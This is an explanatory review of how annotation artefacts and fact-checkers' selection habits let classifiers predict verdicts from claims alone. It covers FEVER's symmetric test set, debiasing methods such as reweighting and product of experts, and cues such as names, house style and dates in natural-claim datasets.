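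VitaminC pairs each claim with at least two pieces of evidence that lead to different verdicts. Wording alone doesn't determine the verdict, because the same claim is right in one pairing and wrong or undecided in another. According to *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021), a classifier that saw only the claims scored 50 percent on the part of the dataset that comes from real Wikipedia revisions, the same as always answering "supports".

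| Dataset | What the writers did | Baseline (%) | Claim only (%) | Share of distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Wrote true, possible and false sentences about a caption | 34.3 | 67.0 | 50% |
| FEVER | Altered claims based on Wikipedia | 33.3 | 61.7 | 43% |
| AmbiFC, two verdicts | Reworded search questions | 68.6 | 71.7 | 10% |
| SciFact | Negated claims, avoiding "not" | 41 | 44.5 | 5% |
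| FEVEROUS | Wrote true and false claims to order, under monitoring | 56 | 58 | 5% |
| VitaminC, real revisions | Wrote claims to fit contrasting evidence | 50 | 50 | 0% |

The scale makes SNLI and FEVER look somewhat worse than they should, because their test claims are evenly divided among the verdicts. Suppose a phrase lowers the chance of "supports" by five points. In a dataset where half the claims are supported and half refuted, the best guess for claims with that phrase becomes "refutes", and accuracy goes up. In FEVEROUS, where 56 percent of claims are supported, the chance falls only to 51 percent, and the best guess is still "supports". Weak artefacts can therefore go unnoticed in an unbalanced dataset. This is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 43 and 5 percent, because phrases like "refused to" would change the best guess in either dataset.

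## Do verifiers trained on crowd-written claims rely on those patterns, and can they be stopped?

FEVER's claims contain phrases, such as "did not", that hint at the label. An ordinary verifier also receives the evidence, and might ignore these phrases because the evidence is more informative. To test whether verifiers do this, Schuster and colleagues built a test set on which the phrases don't help predict the label and measured how much worse verifiers did.

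### The symmetric test set

The construction starts with a FEVER claim and evidence that supports it, such as "Tim Roth is an English actor" and the Wikipedia sentence that describes him as an English actor and director. The researchers then wrote a second pair by hand, in which the evidence supports a contrary claim. Here, they wrote the claim "Tim Roth is an American actor" and replaced "English" with "American" in a copy of the Wikipedia sentence. Swapping the evidence between the two pairs creates two more pairs, in which the evidence refutes the claim.

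| Claim | Evidence | Verdict | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth is an English actor | Roth is an English actor and director | Supports | FEVER |
| Roth is an American actor | Roth is an American actor and director | Supports | Written by hand |
| Roth is an English actor | Roth is an American actor and director | Refutes | Exchange |
| Roth is an American actor | Roth is an English actor and director | Refutes | Exchange |

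Each claim now appears once with each verdict, and so does each piece of evidence. For any phrase w in the claims, the probability p(l|w) of either verdict l is exactly 0.5, so a classifier that sees only the claims is right half the time.

Schuster and colleagues did this for 239 FEVER pairs, 99 supported and 140 refuted, which gave 956 pairs, and left out NEI. Two people labelled a random 285 of the pairs and agreed with the intended verdict in 94 percent of cases (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88). Some of the labels are doubtful. One claim is that the gang member Stanley Williams moved from Cuba to California at the age of 15, but the evidence meant to support it mentions only his gang's roots in Los Angeles. By FEVER's strict rules, this pair would be NEI.

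Three verifiers trained on FEVER were less accurate on the new pairs than on FEVER's own supported and refuted claims. Accuracy fell from 81.8 to 58.7 percent for NSMN, the leading system from FEVER's first contest. It fell from 86.2 to 58.3 percent for BERT, and from 80.8 to 55.9 percent for ESIM, an older network without a pretrained language model.

### What the drop measures

These scores are only slightly above the 50 percent expected from guessing, but they cover only the pairs that Schuster and colleagues generated, and a verifier that ignored the evidence would score lower on those. If it judged by the claim alone and was right about the original pair, it would get one of the three new pairs right, or 33 percent. It would give the original claim the same answer with the invented evidence, where that answer is wrong, and it would give one answer to both pairs that contain the invented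 claim, where it is right for only one. NSMN's 58.7 percent is well above that. Since NSMN was right about all 239 original pairs, its accuracy on the full 956 would be about 69 percent, against 50 percent for a claim-only verifier.

Schuster and colleagues chose only originals that NSMN had classified correctly, because they wanted to see how its performance changed on new versions of pairs it could already handle. This choice also made the test harder for NSMN. It removed every case in which a stock phrase had led NSMN to the wrong answer on the original and would have led it to the right one after the exchange. NSMN gets 81.8 percent of a random sample right. If the originals had been drawn that way, a verifier with the same accuracy that ignored the evidence would have scored about 39 percent on the new pairs instead of 33. The selection could therefore account for up to six points of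 NSMN's fall, and probably less of BERT's, since BERT's answers weren't used to choose the pairs.

A more serious difficulty is that the invented evidence often contradicts real facts. Tim Roth is in fact English, and other invented sentences state that Aristotle never visited Athens and that Magic Johnson played only for the Giants. A verifier that ignored stock phrases and judged claims by what it remembered from Wikipedia would fail in the same way as one that relied on "did not". Both would judge the claim correctly with the original evidence and incorrectly once the evidence changed. The symmetric set therefore shows whether a verifier uses the evidence, but not what it uses instead.

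Two results suggest that memory isn't the main cause, at least for these models. ESIM used word vectors rather than a language model trained on Wikipedia, yet it fell by 25 points, compared with 28 for BERT. And when Schuster and colleagues weakened the link between stock phrases and verdicts in the training data, ESIM and BERT each gained more than three points on the new pairs. Memory could still account for a good part of the remaining drop, as could the style of the invented evidence. Wikipedia seldom lists places that people never visited, so a verifier trained on its sentences was trained on little such text.

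Later studies report much higher scores for untreated models. Thorne and Vlachos give 74.8 percent for BERT and 78.3 for RoBERTa, partly because they used a different release of the data. *Symmetric evaluation set based on the FEVER (fact verification) dataset*, the notes to Schuster, Shah and colleagues' public release, describes a second version with new cases, split into 708 pairs for development and 712 for testing. This version seems to contain whole sets of four, including the easy originals, since both numbers are divisible by four and 712 isn't divisible by three. Scores on the first version seem to cover 717 pairs, three for each of the 239 originals. The best published score on it at the time, 66.25 percent, is 475 out of 717, and no whole number out of 956, the total with the originals included, gives that percentage.

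In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) tested the same BERT models on both versions. The models averaged 57.9 percent accuracy on the first and 64.4 percent on the second. The difference is about what one would expect from including the originals in the second version. If BERT labels 86 percent of the originals correctly, its usual rate on FEVER, and 57.9 percent of the rest, it scores 65 percent overall.

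Utama and colleagues measured 64.4 percent and Thorne and Vlachos measured 74.8, with the same kind of model and apparently the same test pairs, so the difference must come from training. One possible cause is the text paired with NEI claims in place of evidence. The symmetric set has no NEI pairs, so every NEI answer is wrong, and how readily a model gives that answer depends on the NEI examples it has seen. Schuster and colleagues took this text from NSMN's search results, while Thorne and Vlachos took random sentences from the Wikipedia page closest to the claim. Neither study isolates the effect of this choice. The ten-point difference is larger than the gain from most of the remedies below, so a remedy is best judged against the untreated model in the same study.

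### Changing how the model learns

Schuster and colleagues' own remedy is to *reweight* the training examples. Each example i gets a weight of 1 + αᵢ, where αᵢ is zero or more. For a phrase w and a verdict c, they define the bias

b(w, c) = (total weight of claims with phrase w and verdict c) / (total weight of claims with phrase w)

and choose the weights that minimise

Σ_w max_c b(w, c) + λ‖α‖.

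The first term is smallest when every phrase is spread evenly over the verdicts, and the second keeps the weights from growing too large. The verifier then trains as usual, except that each example's error counts in proportion to its weight. If "did not" were the only phrase considered, lowering its refuted share from 83 percent to a third would require giving the non-refuted claims that contain it almost ten times their normal weight.

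The weights balanced the phrases almost perfectly. The refuted share for "did not" fell to 0.35, and the shares for all ten of the strongest phrases ended up between 0.30 and 0.35. But BERT's accuracy on the new pairs rose only from 58.3 to 61.6 percent, and its accuracy on FEVER fell from 86.2 to 84.6 percent. In five later runs, the average gain on the new pairs was similar, from 57.5 to 61.6 percent, with no loss on FEVER. BERT still got nearly two in five of the new pairs wrong, so individual phrases can't be the whole problem.

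Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, let a claim-only classifier find the patterns instead of listing phrases. In their *product of experts*, the classifier and the verifier each assign a probability to every verdict, and training uses the combined probability

p(y) = p_B(y) · p_M(y) / Σ_k p_B(k) · p_M(k),

where B is the claim-only (bias) model and M is the main model. The loss is −log p(y) for the correct verdict y, and training adjusts M to reduce it. After training, the researchers discard B and use M on its own.

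Suppose there are two possible verdicts, M gives each a probability of 0.5, and B gives "refutes" a probability of 0.9 because the claim contains "did not". If the claim is refuted, the combined probability of the right verdict is 0.9 and the loss is 0.11, compared with 0.69 for M alone, so training changes M little. If the claim is supported, the combined probability of the right verdict is 0.1 and the loss is 2.3, so training pushes M to learn whatever in the evidence outweighs the phrase. M therefore learns mostly from examples that the claim-only classifier gets wrong or classifies with low confidence.

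Their alternative, *debiased focal loss*, multiplies the verifier's ordinary loss on each example by (1 − p_B(y))^γ, where p_B(y) is the probability the claim-only classifier gives to the correct verdict and γ is set to 2. The loss is multiplied by 0.01 when that probability is 0.9 and by 0.81 when it is 0.1.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report the largest gain of any method that uses only FEVER's own training data. Product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on the symmetric set from 56.5 to 66.3 percent, and debiased focal loss raised it to 64.0. With the focal loss, accuracy on FEVER fell from 86.0 to 83.1. Product of experts apparently didn't reduce FEVER accuracy, which they report as 86.5, although a later paper that quotes their results gives 84.5.

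The gain was much smaller when Utama and colleagues tried product of experts. Over five runs, BERT's accuracy rose from 57.9 to 61.7 percent on the first version and from 64.4 to 65.5 on the second, while its FEVER accuracy fell from 85.8 to 83.3. They trained the claim-only classifier beforehand, whereas Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained both models together, which may explain some of the difference. Chance may also explain some of it, because there were only a few hundred test pairs and scores vary by a point or more between runs.

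Utama and colleagues attribute the loss on FEVER to wasted data, because a model that barely learns from easy examples effectively trains on fewer examples. Their method, *confidence regularisation*, keeps all the examples but makes the model less sure of the suspicious ones. They first train an ordinary verifier, the teacher. They then raise each of its probabilities to the power 1 − β, where β is the probability that a claim-only classifier gives to the right verdict, and rescale the results to add up to 1. Finally, they train a second verifier to reproduce these adjusted probabilities. With two verdicts and a β of 0.8, a teacher's confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.61. The method raised BERT's accuracy from 57.9 to 60.5 percent on the first version and slightly improved it on FEVER, to 86.4 percent.

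All these methods require someone to have noticed that the verdict can be predicted from the claim alone. In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) tried to remove that requirement. They replaced the claim-only classifier with TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters compared with BERT's 110 million, and gave it both the claim and the evidence. They expected such a small model to learn mainly the easy patterns. They then examined 1,000 MultiNLI training examples that it got wrong with high confidence. It had predicted contradiction in 46 percent of them, nearly always where the hypothesis contained a negative word, and entailment in 51 percent, mostly where the two sentences shared many words.

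TinyBERT scored 69.4 percent on FEVER but only 43.1 percent on the symmetric set. Training BERT in a product of experts with TinyBERT raised BERT's accuracy on the symmetric set from 55.1 to 60.0 percent, with a standard deviation of 3.3 over six runs, but lowered its accuracy on FEVER from 85.6 to 82.0 percent. Adding back some of the ordinary loss recovered most of the lost FEVER accuracy but gave up about half of the gain on the symmetric set.

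The small model has to be weak enough to leave the main model examples to learn from. When Sanh and colleagues used one with 41 million parameters, it solved so many MultiNLI examples properly that the main model's accuracy there fell to 28 percent. But the best size also depends on the bias. *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers* (2022) reports that a full-size BERT works best as the bias model for patterns in FEVER's claims, and a tiny one for patterns in its evidence. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) used a copy of the main model trained on a small sample of the data as the bias model. They gained two to three points on the symmetric set, nearly as much as methods that target the claims directly.

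Thorne and Vlachos took a more direct approach. They further trained FEVER models on the 708 symmetric development pairs and tested them on the other 712. BERT's accuracy on the test pairs rose from 74.8 to 87.1 percent, but its accuracy on FEVER dropped from 86.9 to 78.8 percent. The further training had begun to erase what the model learned from FEVER, partly because the new pairs contain no "not enough info" (NEI) examples.

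To limit this, they used *elastic weight consolidation*, which penalises changes to the parameters that matter most for the original task. The loss becomes

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where L_new is the loss on the symmetric pairs, θᵢ* is the value of parameter i after training on FEVER, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the model's predictions on FEVER are to that parameter. A parameter with a low Fᵢ can move freely, while one with a high Fᵢ stays close to its old value. With this penalty BERT scored 85.1 percent on the symmetric pairs and 82.2 on FEVER. RoBERTa went from 78.3 to 89.6 on the symmetric pairs and from 88.1 to 85.1 on FEVER.

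A simpler variant may offer a better trade-off. Thorne and Vlachos also mixed the 708 pairs into FEVER's training data and trained the models from the start. This raised RoBERTa to 87.0 percent on the symmetric set with no loss on FEVER. BERT gained less, reaching 79.2 percent, which they attribute to the new pairs being so few compared with the old ones.

The table compares the remedies as applied to BERT. The two versions of the test set aren't comparable, so each row gives the change within one study.

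| Remedy | Study | Test version | Symmetric set (%) | FEVER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, five runs | Schuster and colleagues | First | 57.5 → 61.6 | 85.9 → 86.0 |
| Product of experts | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | First | 56.5 → 66.3 | 86.0 → 86.5 |
| Product of experts | Utama and colleagues | First | 57.9 → 61.7 | 85.8 → 83.3 |
| Debiased focal loss | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | First | 56.5 → 64.0 | 86.0 → 83.1 |
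| Confidence regularisation | Utama and colleagues | First | 57.9 → 60.5 | 85.8 → 86.4 |
| Product of experts with a weak model | Sanh and colleagues | First | 55.1 → 60.0 | 85.6 → 82.0 |
| Mixing in symmetric pairs | Thorne and Vlachos | Second | 74.8 → 79.2 | 86.9 → 86.9 |
| Further training on symmetric pairs | Thorne and Vlachos | Second | 74.8 → 87.1 | 86.9 → 78.8 |
| The same, with elastic weight consolidation | Thorne and Vlachos | Second | 74.8 → 85.1 | 86.9 → 82.2 |

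The comparison overstates the large advantage of training on symmetric pairs over the other methods, because the same team wrote the training and test pairs using the same procedure. A model can learn patterns specific to that procedure, such as that NEI is never the answer, and score higher without getting better at reading evidence in general.

A higher score also doesn't mean that the model no longer encodes the patterns. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) examined the internal representations of models trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER, and found that information about the bias was easier to extract after debiasing. The main model may still detect the pattern but have learned not to use it in its verdict. If so, further training on biased data could make the model rely on it again.

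### Changing the data

In 2019 Schuster and colleagues thought a symmetric dataset large enough for training would be too expensive. VitaminC is close to being one. Its makers collected about 200 million revisions of Wikipedia pages and used a classifier to select some 305,000 edited sentences. Annotators judged that about 35 percent of these edits changed a fact, and for each of those they wrote two claims where possible. The old sentence had to support the first claim and refute the second, and the new sentence had to do the opposite.

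For example, one edit raised the total sales of the Toyota Prius from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. The annotator wrote one claim that sales were below 5 million and another that they were above it. The exact figures were deliberately left out of both claims, because if supported claims copied more of the evidence than refuted ones did, a verifier could tell them apart by counting shared words.

Revisions of this kind gave 325,724 pairs. Annotators produced another 163,180 pairs from FEVER with the method used for the symmetric set, editing the evidence to reverse the verdict.

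The table shows results from *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* for the larger version of ALBERT, a later relative of BERT. The adversarial set consists of claims that contestants wrote to defeat verifiers trained on FEVER. The "changed verdict" column gives the share of FEVER claims for which the model's answer changed when evidence with the opposite meaning replaced the original.

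| Training data | Symmetric set (%) | Adversarial set (%) | Changed verdict (%) | FEVER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 87.1 | 72.6 | 64.6 | 96.5 |
| FEVER and MultiNLI | 89.8 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 96.8 |
| FEVER and VitaminC | 94.8 | 80.9 | 90.9 | 96.1 |

Adding VitaminC to the training data improved every measure of robustness and lowered the FEVER score by less than half a point. With the smaller ALBERT model, the share of changed verdicts rose from 56 to 86 percent. The quantity of data alone doesn't explain these gains, because adding MultiNLI, which is also large, helped less on the symmetric set and lowered the adversarial score. Accuracy on both the symmetric and adversarial sets also kept rising as VitaminC pairs replaced more of the FEVER pairs in a training set fixed at 100,000 examples.

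The adversarial result is more convincing than the symmetric one because a third of VitaminC was built the same way as the symmetric set. The symmetric score of 94.8 percent can also hardly go higher, because human labellers agreed with only 94 percent of the verdicts in the original set.

In the first row of the table, ALBERT scored 87.1 percent on the symmetric set without debiasing, more than BERT reached with elastic weight consolidation. Both models seem to have been tested on the same 712 pairs, since ALBERT's published scores all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 712. Using a better model can therefore improve accuracy more than debiasing does, even if the model is trained on the same biased claims. But this ALBERT still kept its verdict for a third of the FEVER claims when the evidence was reversed, so the bias problem remains. On VitaminC's real revisions, where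 nobody invented the evidence, it scored only 58.6 percent, although those pairs are also harder because many depend on numbers.

FoolMeTwice changes the writers' incentives instead of the evidence. Its claims come from a game in which players try to fool each other, so they have reason to avoid giveaways such as putting "did not" in every false claim. *Fool Me Twice* (2021) lists the six word pairs most strongly associated with refuted claims in each dataset's training and development sets. In FEVER, four of the six pairs are on both lists. FoolMeTwice's lists have no pairs in common, since the training list consists of pairs like "was the" and "of his", while the development list includes fragments of the name of Pope Innocent III. A classifier that learned the training pairs would therefore get little help from them on new claims. This suggests that the data is cleaner, but it doesn't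 show whether a verifier trained on it makes better use of evidence.

### Can balancing remove every cue?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should help predict the label on its own. They call a task that meets this condition a *competency problem*. With two labels, p(y|w) must be 0.5 for every word w. Even if "amazing" is more common in favourable film reviews, a competent reader doesn't call a review favourable because of that word alone, since it could follow "not" or be sarcastic.

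They then model how human habits break the condition. Suppose that a writer thinks of examples from an unbiased source, but whenever the word w comes up with one of the two labels, the writer rejects the example with probability r and thinks of another. In the resulting dataset, the share of examples with w that have the favoured label is

p(y|w) = 1 / (2 − r).

This is 0.5 if the writer never rejects anything, two thirds if r is 0.5, and 1 if r is 1. To reach 0.83, the refuted share for "did not" in FEVER, r would have to be about 0.8. (FEVER has three unequal verdicts, so this is only an illustration.)

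The size of the dataset doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more claims in the same way doesn't reduce the bias. It also makes weaker biases detectable. A word that occurs n times shows a statistically significant bias once the share of its occurrences with one label exceeds 1/2 + z/(2√n), where z depends on how strict the test is. At a strict z of 5, a word that occurs 100 times needs a share of 75 percent, but one that occurs 10,000 times needs only 52.5 percent. Models do pick up weak biases. When Gardner and colleagues gave a model trained on SNLI a single word as input, it assigned a label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the words most strongly associated with that label than for the least associated ones.

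Hiring more annotators helps only if their habits differ, because individual quirks cancel out but habits that come from shared instructions remain. Editing the data afterwards can work, but under the model's assumptions, edits to any given word should change the label about half the time. FEVER's negations did not meet this condition, since they nearly always turned a true claim into a false one.

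Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept that single words can mislead a model but argue that balancing them across labels isn't enough. Their example is a training set of four reviews: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word occurs once with each label, but a model can still memorise that "very good" is positive and then get "not very good" wrong. Removing that cue requires balancing pairs of words, then groups of three, and so on. Once every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced, each possible text is equally likely to have either label, so the model can learn nothing from the data.

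They illustrate this with the XOR function, which is 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they are the same. Neither bit alone predicts the result, so the data is balanced for single features, and balancing the pairs as well would leave no function to learn. The Tim Roth example has the same structure. If English is 0 and American is 1, the evidence refutes the claim exactly when the claim's bit differs from the evidence's. The symmetric design balances every combination of words within the claim and every combination within the evidence, so only the relation between the two predicts the label. Fact verification therefore has a natural point at which to stop balancing, which a task with a single input lacks, and the dilemma is less severe for VitaminC than for a set of film reviews.

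But the relation between claim and evidence can contain cues of its own. In the Tim Roth example, the supported pairs share one more word than the refuted ones, so a program that counted shared words could get all four right without understanding any of them. VitaminC used a rule against copying to try to prevent this shortcut, which neither a symmetric test nor a claim-only classifier can detect.

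Other researchers object to treating every correlation as a fault. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a small artificial grammar to show that a word can correlate with the label even when changing the word would never change the label, and that a word can matter to the label without correlating with it. Counting words therefore can't identify the harmful patterns without knowledge of the task. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separates features that are irrelevant to the label from features the label depends on. In fact verification, "not" is clearly the second kind. Changing "Magic Johnson did play for the Lakers" to "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers" reverses the verdict, and a verifier that had learned to ignore "not" couldn't tell the two claims apart. The verifier needs to use the word together with the evidence and draw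 no conclusion from the word alone.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also think full balance is undesirable, because readers need default assumptions. For example, a person asked who the president of the United States is will name the current one unless the context suggests another year. This objection is weaker for fact verification, where the verdict is supposed to depend on the supplied evidence and the right answer without enough evidence is NEI. They themselves suggest that models should abstain when the context is insufficient.

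### Debiased models and real claims

The debiasing studies do not seem to have tested any of their treated models on claims from fact-checking sites. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested theirs on 12 other datasets, all of them for natural language inference. Thorne and Vlachos, despite their look at MultiFC and LIAR-PLUS, applied their remedy only to FEVER and MultiNLI. For fact verification they chose FEVER because the symmetric pairs were available for it. (How well training on VitaminC carries over to natural claims is part of the wider question of transfer.)

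A symmetric set of natural claims would be hard to build. Changing one word reverses the verdict on Tim Roth, but to reverse PolitiFact's verdict on Nancy Pelosi's claim about cheaper insurance for everybody, someone would have to invent a study with different findings and make it consistent with the journalists' other sources.

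## Are claims from fact-checking sites free of such patterns?

Natural claims also contain wording that predicts the verdict, and the evidence that comes with them often adds little. Thorne and Vlachos, whose RoBERTa model gained 27 points on FEVER when given the evidence, ran the same comparison on two natural datasets. Adding the accompanying text lowered accuracy from 46.0 to 44.8 percent on MultiFC and from 28.7 to 20.5 percent on LIAR-PLUS. It also lowered accuracy, from 72.6 to 70.5 percent, when they dropped LIAR-PLUS's neutral grade and merged the others into "true" and "false".

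Thorne and Vlachos consider annotators' shortcuts a worse problem than the political viewpoints behind the patterns in natural claims. But the same numbers also favour FEVER, which, as they point out, is the only one of the three datasets that requires evidence. A high score on FEVER is therefore some indication that a model can use evidence, while a high score on the other two may not be. Because a verifier has to judge claims against evidence, this defect in the other two datasets seems more serious than annotators' shortcuts.

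PolitiFact's verdicts are harder to predict from the claim alone than FEVER's. On LIAR-PLUS's six grades, the claim-only model closed about 10 percent of the gap between the majority baseline of about 21 percent and a perfect score, compared with 43 percent on FEVER. With only two verdicts, it closed between a quarter and a third of the gap, depending on whether "barely true" counts as true or false, compared with 58 percent on FEVER.

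The drop on LIAR-PLUS may also be due more to the training than to the evidence. An accuracy of 20.5 percent is no better than always giving the same grade, so the model given both inputs had apparently learned nothing. Thorne and Vlachos describe the accompanying text as "not evidential", but Glockner and colleagues note that it comes from the fact-checkers' own articles and class it as sufficient to justify the verdict.

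### Evidence without the claim

*Automatic Fake News Detection* (Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima, 2021) added a third condition, in which the model sees the evidence but not the claim. The model should do badly here, because it doesn't have the claim it is supposed to check. A model that reasons from evidence should do best when it has both the claim and the evidence.

They took 13,581 PolitiFact claims and 5,069 Snopes claims from MultiFC, along with the snippets from each claim's Google results, except those from the site that had checked the claim. They trained a random forest (a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees), an LSTM (an older type of neural network) and BERT. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent.

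| Claims | Model | Most common verdict | Claim only | Evidence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | Random forest | 19.8 | 25.4 | 30.1 | 31.0 |
| PolitiFact | LSTM | 19.8 | 23.7 | 29.0 | 28.8 |
| PolitiFact | BERT | 19.8 | 27.5 | 35.1 | 28.5 |
| Snopes | Random forest | 64.3 | 47.3 | 50.4 | 55.0 |
| Snopes | LSTM | 64.3 | 40.8 | 49.5 | 52.9 |
| Snopes | BERT | 64.3 | 53.3 | 53.1 | 55.6 |

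The best result on PolitiFact came from BERT without the claim, and adding the claim lowered its score by almost seven points. Extra information shouldn't make a model worse, so BERT had evidently learned to use the combined inputs badly. When Hansen and colleagues removed the snippets one by one, the combined BERT's macro-F1 hardly changed, which means it had relied mostly on the claim. The random forest and the LSTM got worse quickly, but seeing the claim had barely helped them.

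On Snopes, all three models were most accurate when given both the claim and the evidence, which looks more like reasoning. But 64.3 percent of those claims are "false", so a program that always answered "false" would have been more accurate than every model in the table. Macro-F1 is a fairer measure here, because that program would score only 0.16, while the models scored between 0.23 and 0.32. Adding the claim to the evidence didn't improve any model's macro-F1.

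Evidence alone can predict the verdict because a search for a false claim tends to return different pages from a search for a true one. Some of these pages repeat a fact-checker's verdict. *Automatic Fake News Detection* (2022), a follow-up with the same main title, concludes that the models respond to features typical of fake news rather than to whether the evidence supports the claim. Hansen and colleagues give the example of the claims that the earth is round and that it is flat. A search could return the same pages for both, so a model that used only those pages would get one of them wrong.

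### What fact-checkers choose to check

Some patterns in natural claims come from how journalists choose which claims to check. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) lists PolitiFact's criteria. A claim must be verifiable, and PolitiFact prefers claims that are potentially misleading, influential or likely to be repeated, or that a typical reader would question. Several of these criteria favour false claims. Smart Politics (2011), a University of Minnesota blog, quotes PolitiFact's editor, Bill Adair, explaining in 2009 that his staff checked statements they thought were wrong.

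True claims are therefore scarce, at PolitiFact and elsewhere. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) analysed about 116,000 verdicts from 39 fact-checking organisations and found that 8 percent were "true", or 11 percent including "mostly true". The share fell from 13 percent in 2015–2018 to 5 percent in 2022–2024. Among the 26 organisations with at least 500 checks, the median share was 1.1 percent.

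The scarcity of true claims probably comes from how fact-checkers select what to check, since people doubt many true statements too. Wack and Warren also collected posts on the social network X that users had asked its AI assistant, Grok, to verify. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4 percent of them to be true. One organisation in their sample, Wisconsin Watch, answers questions from readers, and 73.7 percent of its verdicts were "true".

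Selection can make a word predictive even if it predicts nothing in ordinary speech. For claims that contain a word w,

odds of false among checked claims = odds of false among all claims × P(checked | false, w) / P(checked | true, w).

If half of all claims about vaccines are true, but journalists are nine times as likely to check a false one, then 90 percent of the vaccine claims in the dataset will be false. If the ratio were nine for every subject, the dataset would contain more false claims overall, but "vaccine" would be no more of a cue than any other word. It becomes a cue when journalists favor false claims more strongly for vaccines than for, say, taxes.

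Selection also differs between sites and over time. In *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) found that 28.7 percent of Snopes articles from January 2016 to August 2022 rated a claim true or mostly true, compared with 11.0 percent of PolitiFact articles. In the MultiFC claims that Hansen and colleagues used, which are mostly older, the order is reversed, with 15.8 percent for Snopes and 33.6 percent for PolitiFact. A model that had learned from MultiFC to associate PolitiFact's style with true claims would have been misled by that association on claims from a few years later.

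Hansen and colleagues' models also did poorly when trained on one site and tested on the other. The best model trained on Snopes was 27.3 percent accurate on PolitiFact, where always answering "false" would have scored 29.8 percent after they merged "pants on fire" into "false". The best model trained on PolitiFact scored 59.7 percent on Snopes, where always answering "false" would have scored 64.3 percent.

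### Names, house style and dates

A claim's topic seems to be a weaker cue to whether it is true than the people it mentions. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) sorted statements checked by American organisations into 202 topics and found 194 of those topics among both the true and the false statements. Topics that were common in one group were usually common in the other (correlation 0.75). But within the same topic, false statements mentioned political elites more often than true ones. This difference came mainly from mentions of Democrats, and the difference for Republicans was not significant.

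Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) tested 26 claim datasets for such cues in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*. For each dataset, they trained a random forest to separate true claims from false ones using only the 40 most frequent words, then compared its macro-F1 with that of random guessing, which is about 50 on a scale of 0 to 100. They flagged six datasets, all of them collections of real posts or news claims. The highest scores were 82.2 for IFND, a set of Indian news claims, and 77.1 for MM-COVID, a multilingual set about the pandemic.

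In TruthSeeker2023, which scored 66.8, the cue was politicians' names. All 2,584 tweets that mention Kamala Harris are false, as are 99.6 percent of the 10,664 that mention Joe Biden, but only 37 percent of those that mention Donald Trump are. Much of this comes from how its makers built the dataset. They searched Twitter for keywords from 1,400 PolitiFact claims, which produced 180,000 tweets, so a single false claim about Harris could become a hundred or more false examples with her name in them.

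IFND takes its true claims from newspapers and broadcasters, and its false ones from the fact-checking columns of other outlets. The word "fact" occurs 9,384 times, 99.8 percent of them in false claims, presumably because those columns put "fact check" in their headlines. "Court" appears in true claims 92 percent of the time. A model trained on IFND can therefore learn to tell fact-checkers' headlines from newspapers' instead of learning to judge whether a claim is true.

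Careful cleaning removes some of this house style. Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues did this for *FACTors*, the dataset behind Wack and Warren's figures. They reviewed the 500 most common three- to six-word phrases and deleted 105 that did not belong to a claim or verdict, such as "Here's the truth". Names can't be deleted in the same way, because a claim about Harris needs her name.

Dates can also predict the verdict. Thibault and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier only on the date of each claim or, for tweets, on the first three digits of the tweet's ID, which depend on when it was posted. The classifier reached a macro-F1 of 95.9 on Twitter16 and 85.6 on Twitter15. In both datasets, researchers had collected the rumours and the ordinary tweets in different ways.

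The effect is weaker in collections of fact-checks. ClaimsKG, which covers 13 fact-checking sites from 1996 to 2023, scored 62.3, and X-Fact, which covers 85 sites in 25 languages, scored 61.5. The share of true verdicts has declined over time, so older claims are more likely to be true, which may explain part of these scores. LIAR-New, which covers about a year of PolitiFact claims, scored only 53.7. Thibault and colleagues couldn't run the test on FEVER because its claims have no dates.

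### Why FEVER passes the keyword test

FEVER passed the keyword test with a score of 41.3, although a claim-only classifier can tell its supported and refuted claims apart 79 percent of the time. A score this far below random guessing suggests that the random forest hardly used the words.

On five datasets, the forest seems to have given practically every claim the more common label. Thibault and colleagues count 46.75 percent of FEVER's claims as true and 19.65 percent as false, and leave out the rest, so 70.4 percent of the claims in the test are true. A program that always answers "true" has an F1 of 82.6 for true claims and 0 for false ones. Its macro-F1 is 41.3, exactly the forest's published score. The same calculation reproduces the scores for FEVEROUS (37.4) and LIAR (39.5) and, with "false" as the constant answer, those for COVID-Fact (40.6) and ClaimsKG (44.0).

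The test probably left out FEVER's strongest cue, the word "not". Before choosing the 40 words, Thibault and colleagues removed stop-words, very common words such as "the" and "of". They don't name the list they used, but standard English lists include "not". If "not" had been among the 40 words, the forest should have labelled most claims with "did not" as false, because 83 percent of such claims in the training data are refuted, and the score would have risen above 41.3. The word was either removed as a stop-word or too rare to make the top 40.

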